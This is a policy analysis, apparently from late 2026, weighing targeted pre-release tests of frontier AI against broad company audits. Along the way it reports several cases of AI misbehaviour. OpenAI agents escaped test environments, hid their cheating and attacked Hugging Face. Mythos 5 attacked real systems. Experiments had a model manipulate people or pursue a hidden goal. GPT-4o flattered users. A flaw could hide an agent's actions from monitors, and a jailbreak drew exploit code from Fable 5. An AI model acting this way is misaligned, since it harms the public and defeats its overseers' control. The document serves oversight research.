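In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to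 AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

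These results show that AI can persuade people, but how much harm this would cause remains uncertain. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. A political campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

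It's unclear what a release test for persuasion would decide. The six models in the study were already public, and a rule against releasing models more persuasive than human experts would probably have blocked most of them. Slowing a model to human speed would remove its persuasive advantage but also make it worse at other tasks. The same skill that could mislead voters also raised money for a children's charity.

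A narrower test would look for manipulation, which the EU's code of practice already makes developers assess. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, while others read cards that argued for one side.

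One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while another had only a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. A test that counted tactics would have rated the first version over three times as manipulative, but the two were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy. Results also differed by subject and country, with India standing out from the other two countries, so a pass in one country may be weak evidence about another.

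Akbulut and colleagues reply that manipulating someone is wrong even if it fails. That is a fair reason to count a model's manipulative tactics, but a weaker reason to block its release.

A release test could usefully measure how accurate a model's claims are when it tries to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people mostly couldn't tell the difference. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Developers could instruct a model to persuade, fact-check its claims automatically, and publish the results. Regulators could then compare models without setting a limit on persuasiveness.

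The one exception is a model's ability to persuade its own overseers to ignore a danger. This could lead to severe harm, but the test for it belongs with those for loss of control.

### One hiring model, many employers

Testers can measure discrimination quite precisely in a fixed setting. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), 14 models screened pairs of fictional job applicants who were identical except for names that Americans associate with Black or white people. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

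A model adds to discrimination only if it discriminates more than the recruiter it replaces. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which large American employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 points. Compared with those employers, GPT-3.5-turbo would have made hiring slightly less fair, and a newer model with no gap would make it fairer.

But as with bank loans, the outcome depends on how each employer uses the model, including the cut-off score it chooses. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a model to give 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants a score out of 100. Men average 72 and women 70, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

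If the chain has many jobs to fill and interviews everyone who scores above 60, it will see about 885 men and 841 women, so a woman's chance of an interview is 95% of a man's. If it has few jobs and interviews only people who score above 85, it will see about 97 men and 67 women, and her chance falls to 69% of his. These numbers are invented. The model and its scores are the same in both cases, so a developer can't certify the model as fair without knowing the cut-off.

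How much a model discriminates in hiring also depends on the employer's instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias in a simple test of several models that were told not to discriminate. When the test included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black and female candidates, and their written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

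Taking names off applications doesn't remove the bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models anonymous CVs from a Singaporean setting that still listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could usually infer ethnicity and gender from these clues, and tended to favour Chinese and white men. The size of the bias depended on whether a model compared two candidates directly or scored them all for a shortlist. Asking the models for reasons sometimes made it worse. The two American studies mostly found a preference for women, so a regulator that tested only one setting could correct for a bias in the wrong direction.

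Testing more settings before release would help a little, but the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that broadening an evaluation from a model to a whole system introduces many more sources of variation. Someone would also have to choose a definition of fairness. A scholar quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) says there are about 21 mathematical definitions, which generally conflict.

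Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every setting they tried by editing how a model represents race and gender internally. An employer that rents a model over the internet can't make that edit. The audit should still take place at the employer, but the best repair may have to come from the developer. The law should therefore give auditors a way to send the developer their findings.

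### Scams need labour more than skill

Few people deny that AI-assisted fraud is real. Even the White House's deregulatory framework of March 2026 singles out impersonation scams that target older people, as Saubestre (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*. It is less clear that more capable models make fraud much worse.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers used to limit scams. If a gang of ten people each held 20 conversations a day and 1% of their targets paid up, they would find two victims a day. If a brilliant model made them twice as persuasive, they would find four. A mediocre chatbot that was half as persuasive as the gang but could hold 20,000 conversations a day would find 100.

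A pre-release test of persuasive skill would measure the smaller of these effects. Almost any fluent model can produce the larger effect, including open-weight models that criminals can already download, so blocking a new model would prevent little fraud.

Mass fraud leaves traces, because a gang needs thousands of accounts and somewhere to receive the money. Social networks and banks can look for these traces whichever model the gang uses, and a developer can watch for customers who run thousands of near-identical conversations. A release test could still cover specific tools. For example, testers can easily check whether a voice-copying product will copy a stranger's voice without proof of consent.

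### Sexual images and users in distress

In January 2026, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X. It acted on reports that people had used X's chatbot, Grok, to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* cites a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts from around the new year. Over half of the images studied showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The study shows that the problem went well beyond a few clever users, but not how many images broke the law, because Google's Gemini judged the ages and a picture of someone in few clothes isn't necessarily illegal.

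A basic test of whether a system will produce nude images of real people is cheap. Testers give the system photographs of consenting adults, ask it in a few hundred different ways to undress them, and count how often it complies. They must not create such images of children, but they can check whether the system refuses the request and stop it before it generates anything. China's assessors already count refusals in a similar way for forbidden content. The test would catch a product that complies with a plain request, though it can't rule out that some trick would work, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove its filters.

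These images are usually left off the list because they don't meet the laws' definitions of catastrophe, which are based on deaths and billions of dollars in damage. That is a good reason not to block a whole model, with all its other uses, because of a bad image filter, but the developer should still fix the filter before launching the image feature.

British law already has a similar rule for online services, though not for frontier models. Under the Online Safety Act, a service must update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change. Ofcom is investigating whether X did so (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*), and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Requiring an assessment before a significant change suits this hazard better than requiring one before a new model's release, because a company can add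 an image editor to a chatbot at any time.

But enforcement after launch is slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Such measures limit the damage, but a victim can't be sure that every copy is gone, so a cheap check before launch is also worthwhile.

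Psychological harm is harder to test for. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, which the company disputes. The lawsuit alone does not prove the claim, and a suicide may have many causes. In a simpler case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company admitted that it had no specific test for this before launch.

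A model's responses to suicidal or delusional users are fairly easy to test. A tester, or a second AI model, can play a user who describes suicidal thoughts or a growing delusion over a long conversation, and record whether the model encourages them or directs the user to help. The results need careful interpretation, because Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Emotional dependence is harder to test because it may take months to develop, and no ethical experiment can try to induce it in vulnerable people. It can only be measured by following real users over time.

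### Oversight along the whole chain

In May 2026, when the Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models, the research institute Data & Society objected that the plans covered too little. The institute's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* argues that preventing documented harms requires several kinds of oversight throughout development and deployment, not just one laboratory test. It points to audits, assessments of a system's wider effects, and privacy protections. It also quotes one of CAISI's own reports, which calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice".

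The California committee describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted in 2017. The tool was highly accurate in internal tests, but a later study of its use found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool and most of the discriminatory systems the committee lists were narrow prediction programs, so a law on frontier models would not have covered them, however many hazards it named.

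Data & Society asks for other checks besides a release test, so a government could accept its case and still require tests before release for only a few hazards. That works only if the other checks exist. Leaving discrimination to laws on how AI is used depends on legislatures passing those laws and keeping them.

Colorado's AI Act, the first comprehensive state law of its kind, has lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments, according to MacCleery (2026) in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*. New York City, however, requires yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools, and the California committee reports that specialist auditing firms have formed since the city passed that law. These audits can examine the actual instructions, applicants and cut-off, and the supermarket example shows that this is essential.

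Lawsuits can fill some of the gap. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against job applicants. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications. The plaintiffs filed the case in 2023, and three years later the court was still deciding which claims could go ahead. Few similar cases exist, partly because many applicants never learn that software screened them. A duty to tell them would make liability work better.

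Saubestre adds that scale can change the nature of discrimination. A landlord who unfairly rejects one tenant does limited damage, but software that screens thousands of applications can repeat the same unfair decision without anyone noticing the pattern. If many employers or landlords rely on the same model, an applicant may have nowhere else to apply. This weakens the claim that the harm is too small to matter and is a good reason to collect results across companies rather than audit each one separately.

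For persuasion and fraud, incident monitoring would probably achieve more than audits or lawsuits, because the model's skill matters less than how widely people use it. Developers could report large influence or scam operations they find on their services, and regulators could compare those reports with what banks and social networks see.

A release law could still include the tests for sexual images and for dangerous replies to people in crisis, because they cost little and reveal faults that developers can fix. The developer should have to publish the results and fix serious failures before turning on the affected feature. A false alarm would then delay an image editor or a companion chatbot for a few days without delaying the whole model.

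## What would a short list of hazards miss, and would a broad audit find it?

A short list can leave out a hazard that turns out to matter. It can also name the right hazard but lead examiners to test the wrong system, for instance a finished product when the danger lies in an internal tool. Supporters of broad audits worry about both problems.

### The case for looking wider

Developers rarely add abilities to a model one at a time. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it too, so legislators who list hazards have to guess what the next round of general training will produce. Companies may also train their models to pass a fixed test. Axios quotes a warning that this may be happening when every model scores 95% on a benchmark.

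A test result can also stop being true without any change to the model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The developer loosens a filter, adds a tool or sends some customers' requests to a different model, and the product no longer behaves like the one that passed. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when a software agent breaks the request into many small steps.

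Other dangers never show up in a model test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that controls on a model offer no protection if someone steals its weights. The National Interest (2026) blames the Hugging Face attack on company decisions that somebody could have reviewed, such as giving the agents the tool that let them reach the internet. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. No model test measures how long a developer takes to notice an attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version also comes too late to catch an attack that starts during development.

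A model test also does not show whether a company keeps its promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having done everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that a later policy had replaced the 2023 one, and that its current policy does set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete found the change without an auditor by comparing published documents, but outsiders cannot check promises that a company has not published in this way.

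Gomez and colleagues also expect findings about a company to stay valid longer than findings about a model, because new jailbreaks quickly make a model test obsolete, while the rules on who can stop a release seldom change. They did not measure this, and Anthropic's policy changed at least twice in the 20 months before Opus 4 came out.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues still have the most detailed proposal for broad audits. Their four risk categories include weapons, fraud, sexual images and the accidental deletion of important files. The categories leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues grade each audit by how much confidence it can give. To see what the grades mean, suppose auditors had arrived at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

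**Limited assurance** takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test one system through an outside connection, can switch off its filters, and read a few internal documents. They mostly take the company's statements on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a policy and the company's documents. They would have missed the attack because it came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

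**Moderate assurance** takes months. The auditors see some of the model's inner workings, read decision records and incident reports, and interview staff in several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that customers are getting the model the company tested. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not problems that fall outside the sample or that the company is hiding. The auditors might have found the warning signs that OpenAI missed if their sample had included the hacking tests.

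**High assurance** is a multi-year audit in which the auditors may examine anything. They follow training runs and releases as they happen, and account for the company's computing power so that it can't train a large model in secret. They would have had a good chance of seeing agents break out of their test environments. Someone could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

At **very high assurance**, auditors assume the company might cheat. Several independent teams inspect it unannounced, hardware keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China. Even then, a new method of evasion might get past the auditors.

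In January 2026 the paper projected that moderate assurance would become practical by the middle of the year, and that high assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. So nobody could yet carry out the audits most likely to have caught the Hugging Face attack.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more immediate step, which is to have outside assessors work in the developer's offices with about as much access as employees who do similar work. Bank examiners and inspectors of nuclear plants and meat factories already work on site. The assessors would begin by examining how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed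 report at least every three months. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would tell readers if the removals affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matured, to the government.

Two early trials found flaws in AI companies' systems for monitoring agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though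 the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

These trials are good evidence for giving assessors inside access, because someone who tested only the public model could not have examined the monitoring systems. They are weaker evidence for broad audits, because each trial concentrated on a narrow set of internal safeguards and so was closer to a targeted test than to an audit of a whole company. When METR's employee was at Anthropic in March, one of the company's four hacking incidents had already happened, in January, but Anthropic found it only months later. METR was not examining those exercises and had no reason to find the incident, but the case shows that an assessor with inside access can miss problems outside the assignment.

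Access has grown since then. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs approval to publish. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. American law doesn't require either company to continue these arrangements.

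### Two proposals for a mandate

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the review found the model unsafe, the developer could not release it. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the review. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act includes audits but doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

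An open-ended audit can find a hazard that nobody thought to list, but it also gives the examiner more discretion. Sexton himself objects to the June order against Anthropic, which followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than a systematic evaluation. When officials lifted the order, they never explained what had made the model safe. The order would have been easier to defend if the law had let them ask whether the model was "safe" in general. The time limits and published evaluations that Sexton wants would help, but neither defines how safe a model must be.

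Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have the government write that standard. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, a federal regulator would set minimum requirements in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

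Examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. A weak framework would therefore fail, although it would not under a law like California's.

At first the government would carry out all the examinations, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. Once the regulator certified that an area had enough verifiers, each developer would also choose one accredited verifier for that area. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier per area and the government would assign another. The government would still carry out some examinations and would always judge for itself whether a framework is adequate.

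The regulator could add areas to the list but could not remove any. This would protect the list from lobbying, but a hazard that proved harmless would stay on it until Congress acted. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### How well did the 2023 list hold up?

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden issued in October 2023, contains a fixed list of hazards that can be tested against later events. Its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model listed three: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

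At the time, the list looked to be based more on predictions than on harms that had already occurred. In a 2023 commentary from the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called all three hazards "somewhat speculative". NTIA later described the evasion of human control as an "as-yet speculative" risk. Because Trump repealed the order in January 2025, we can use later events to judge whether it chose the right hazards, but not to measure its effects.

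| Incident | Within the three hazards? | Could a test of the finished model have given warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Yes, cyberattack | Partly: it could show hacking skill, but the spies also lied to get round the safeguards |
| Break-ins with ARTEX, 2026 | Yes, cyberattack | Hardly, because attackers mostly chose Chinese models |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, cyberattack and evasion of control | No, because an internal research model did most of it |
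| Claude models' attacks on real organisations during exercises, 2026 | Cyberattack yes, evasion of control doubtful | Partly: it could show hacking skill, but not the mistaken internet connection |
| Undressed images from Grok, 2026 | No | Yes, and cheaply |
| Suicide of a 16-year-old, 2025 | No | Partly, if ChatGPT contributed, which OpenAI disputes |
| GPT-4o's excessive flattery, 2025 | No | Probably, but OpenAI had no specific test for it |
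| Theft of AI research from at least two developers | No | No |

The hazards still look well chosen. Cyberattacks and agents that escape their operators' limits were speculative in 2023 and are now real, though no comparable biological attack had happened by February 2026. The wording now looks too narrow. "Deception or obfuscation" fits OpenAI's agents, which tried to hide their cheating, but not Mythos 5, which attacked real systems without trying to evade oversight.

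The list left out harm to users, including the only death in the table. But other parts of the same order dealt with discrimination and consumer protection, so its drafters knew about such harms and chose not to use them to define a dangerous model.

A longer list would have covered the images, the flattery and the replies to a suicidal teenager. It would not have helped with the thefts or with Hugging Face, where an examiner had to look at the company. For the security incidents, then, the bigger gap was in where testers looked rather than in which hazards were on the list. Automated AI research, a development rather than an incident, is an exception because the 2023 definition did not name it.

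This is a rough test. The table contains prominent incidents rather than a random sample, and it can't include any that companies have kept secret. It is also easy to find incidents that fit a heading as wide as "cyberattack". Three years is too short to judge rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year would have a 94% chance of not happening in three years. Where developers took precautions against a listed hazard, such as filters on biology questions, the absence of attacks may mean that the precautions worked.

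Brundage and colleagues ran a similar check on the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. Their four categories covered every incident except those that did not cause very significant harm and those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars. This broad coverage is unsurprising, because two of the categories, "misuse" and "unintended behaviour", include most of what can go wrong with a model. Putting an incident in a category also doesn't show that an auditor would have found the problem beforehand.

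### Would auditors do better?

To compare the two approaches fairly, someone would have to send two teams to the same developer for the same few weeks, one to test the model for listed hazards and one to examine the whole company, then count the serious problems each team found. Nobody appears to have done this. The claim that broad audits find more rests on a few small trials and on experience in other industries.

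Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. A common remedy is to cap the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from any one client, typically at 10% or 15%. That may be impossible in frontier AI, because a firm that audited five developers for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 20% of its income from each. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, rotate the auditors, and pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator.

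An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR goes further and takes no fees. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, AI companies give it access to models and tokens (units of model use), which it also needs for its own research. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. Private testers who check for only one hazard also depend on companies for access, so this problem supports public funding or a legal right of access more than it counts against broad audits.

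The shortage of auditors counts against broad audits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. ARI's final phase would need ten examinations per developer in each cycle, two for each of the five areas, or 50 for five developers. One firm could cover several areas, but many of the best-qualified people own shares in the developers and could not lead audits of them.

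Brundage and colleagues also admit that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for these audits. An auditor can still establish whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether it repaired a known flaw. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on this by having evaluators try to disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The method works best if somebody other than the developer chooses the claims. Whether a company's safety culture is good enough has no clear answer, and auditors without a standard may check paperwork instead.

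Even a good audit helps the public little if its findings stay secret. OpenAI received a 61-page report from its summer trial, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed. METR got better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic. The company could still remove evidence, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed evidence. A law could make those terms standard and require that a regulator receive the full report.

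### Designs that combine the two

The simplest change to a short list is to revise it on fixed dates. Congress would name a few hazards, and an agency would add or drop some under published criteria. Unlike ARI's version, this would let the agency remove a test that had become useless but still caused false alarms. AI abilities can advance faster than any fixed schedule, so a serious incident should also trigger a review. Revision can add missing hazards to the list, but it doesn't address stolen weights or internal models.

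Another design would trigger open-ended testing whenever a new model beat earlier ones by a set margin across many subjects. Outside examiners would then get a few weeks to explore the model without a fixed list. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured attempts to make a model misbehave essential for finding new kinds of failure. The EU's code already requires a search for unlisted risks, but it has developers do the searching. Nobody can set a pass mark for an unidentified hazard, so the examiners should report what they find rather than block the release. The margin should be measured from the last model they examined, because otherwise a developer could avoid the trigger with a series of small improvements.

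A law could also confine company audits to the hazards on the list. For cyberattacks, the auditors would ask who can copy the weights, whether the test environments are really cut off from the internet, which internal models run without filters, and what staff did the last time a monitor raised an alarm. These questions cover both the Hugging Face attack and the theft of a dangerous model. Many of them also call for ordinary security auditors more than AI specialists, which eases the shortage. Illinois's yearly audit is a narrower version of such an audit. An audit limited to the list would still miss Grok's images.

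Somebody also has to employ the auditors. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes a proposal for the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors, so that the same officials don't both write the standards and check compliance. Developers would not pay these assessors. But given the Defense Department's legal dispute with Anthropic, a different department should probably choose them.

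## What do targeted tests and broad audits cost?

Testers' fees and salaries are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Delaying a release can cost far more, but nobody has measured that cost well.

### Budgets and fees

Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (November 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations would cost around $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Wilson, who was arguing for mandatory tests, called this back-of-the-napkin arithmetic, and the figure is now too low. The 2025 laboratory trial in biology cost $1.9 million by itself, and AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range. But training has become more expensive too. Wilson cited a forecast of $1 billion for a training run by 2027, and even $5 million of tests would be 0.5% of that.

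Government testers need a permanent staff as well. CAISI's budget for 2026 is about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan. Of that $84 million, about $25 million would pay for developing tests and standards, and $14 million for running the tests and monitoring the field. Sexton wants at least $100 million, a figure also proposed by the America First Policy Institute and in an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill. The Federation of American Scientists has a more expensive plan that includes high-security computing facilities.

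| Proposal for CAISI | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Current budget, 2026 | $15 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Full version, Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| Sexton's minimum | $100 million |
| Enlarged centre, Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Britain's share of public spending, applied to the US | $850 million |

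Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, it takes in $84 million in about 11 hours.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for a broad audit of a frontier developer, or for compliance with the EU's code of practice, but a rough guess is possible for the auditors' time. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a senior technical employee on a government salary at about $350,000 a year, so METR's six people at Anthropic would cost about $2.1 million a year. The final phase of Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposed scheme needs a total of 50 examinations for five developers. If each took four people three months, that would be 50 person-years, or $17.5 million. Private auditors would charge more, and the developers' staff would spend a lot of time answering questions.

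Even if these guesses are five times too low, large developers could afford both targeted tests and broad audits, so cost is a poor reason to prefer a short list. Finding 50 suitable people would be much harder than paying for the work.

### When does a review hold up a release?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability, and the median leading model has held first place on it for seven weeks. A 30-day review would take about 60% of that time, and the 60 days possible under Gottheimer's bill would exceed it.

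This comparison exaggerates the commercial harm if every rival faces the same wait. Customers would get each model a month later, but each model would still lead for about seven weeks. A developer would lose its lead only if its competitors were exempt or its own review took much longer than theirs.

A review also adds no delay if it finishes before other work the developer has to do anyway. After training, a developer still has to build filters, try to break them, connect the model to its products and find enough computing power to serve customers. If this work takes five weeks, a 30-day review that starts on the first day finishes before the developer is ready. A review that starts on day 21 ends on day 51 and delays the launch by 16 days.

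Officials can start testing for dangerous abilities early because they need the model without its filters. Testing the filters is more likely to cause a delay, because officials can't finish until the developer has finished building them. A late change to the model is also more likely to cause a delay. If a developer keeps training until launch, officials would have to test an earlier version and then repeat a few tests on the final one.

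A broad audit may delay a developer less than a targeted test, provided that the law doesn't require the auditor to sign off before each release. Assessors who work inside a company all year can examine its security and internal models without holding up a launch, though this takes more skilled labour than a separate check at the end.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The June export-control order against Anthropic is the only time so far that the US government has taken a frontier model off the market. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, and Fable 5, which had much stricter filters against hacking, went to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped attack the filters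 for thousands of hours in total, and that none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding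 that the hacking abilities of every developer's models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

At 1 p.m. the next day, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

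The letter cited national security but gave no details. Press reports suggest that more was involved than a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account of a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness".

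Anthropic had some grounds for dismissing the jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code for one of them. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

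Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for later models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

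### What the suspension cost

There is no public estimate of what the suspension cost Anthropic. The loss was probably a small fraction of the company's revenue over those 18 days, because most products stayed on sale and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. That revenue was about $2.3 billion. Quarterly revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second, or $127 million a day. In explaining why growth slowed over the summer, thezvi mentions complaints about Fable's data-retention rule, unpopular models and strong competition, but not the suspension. The retention rule is also a safety measure. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that this loses it goodwill among customers.

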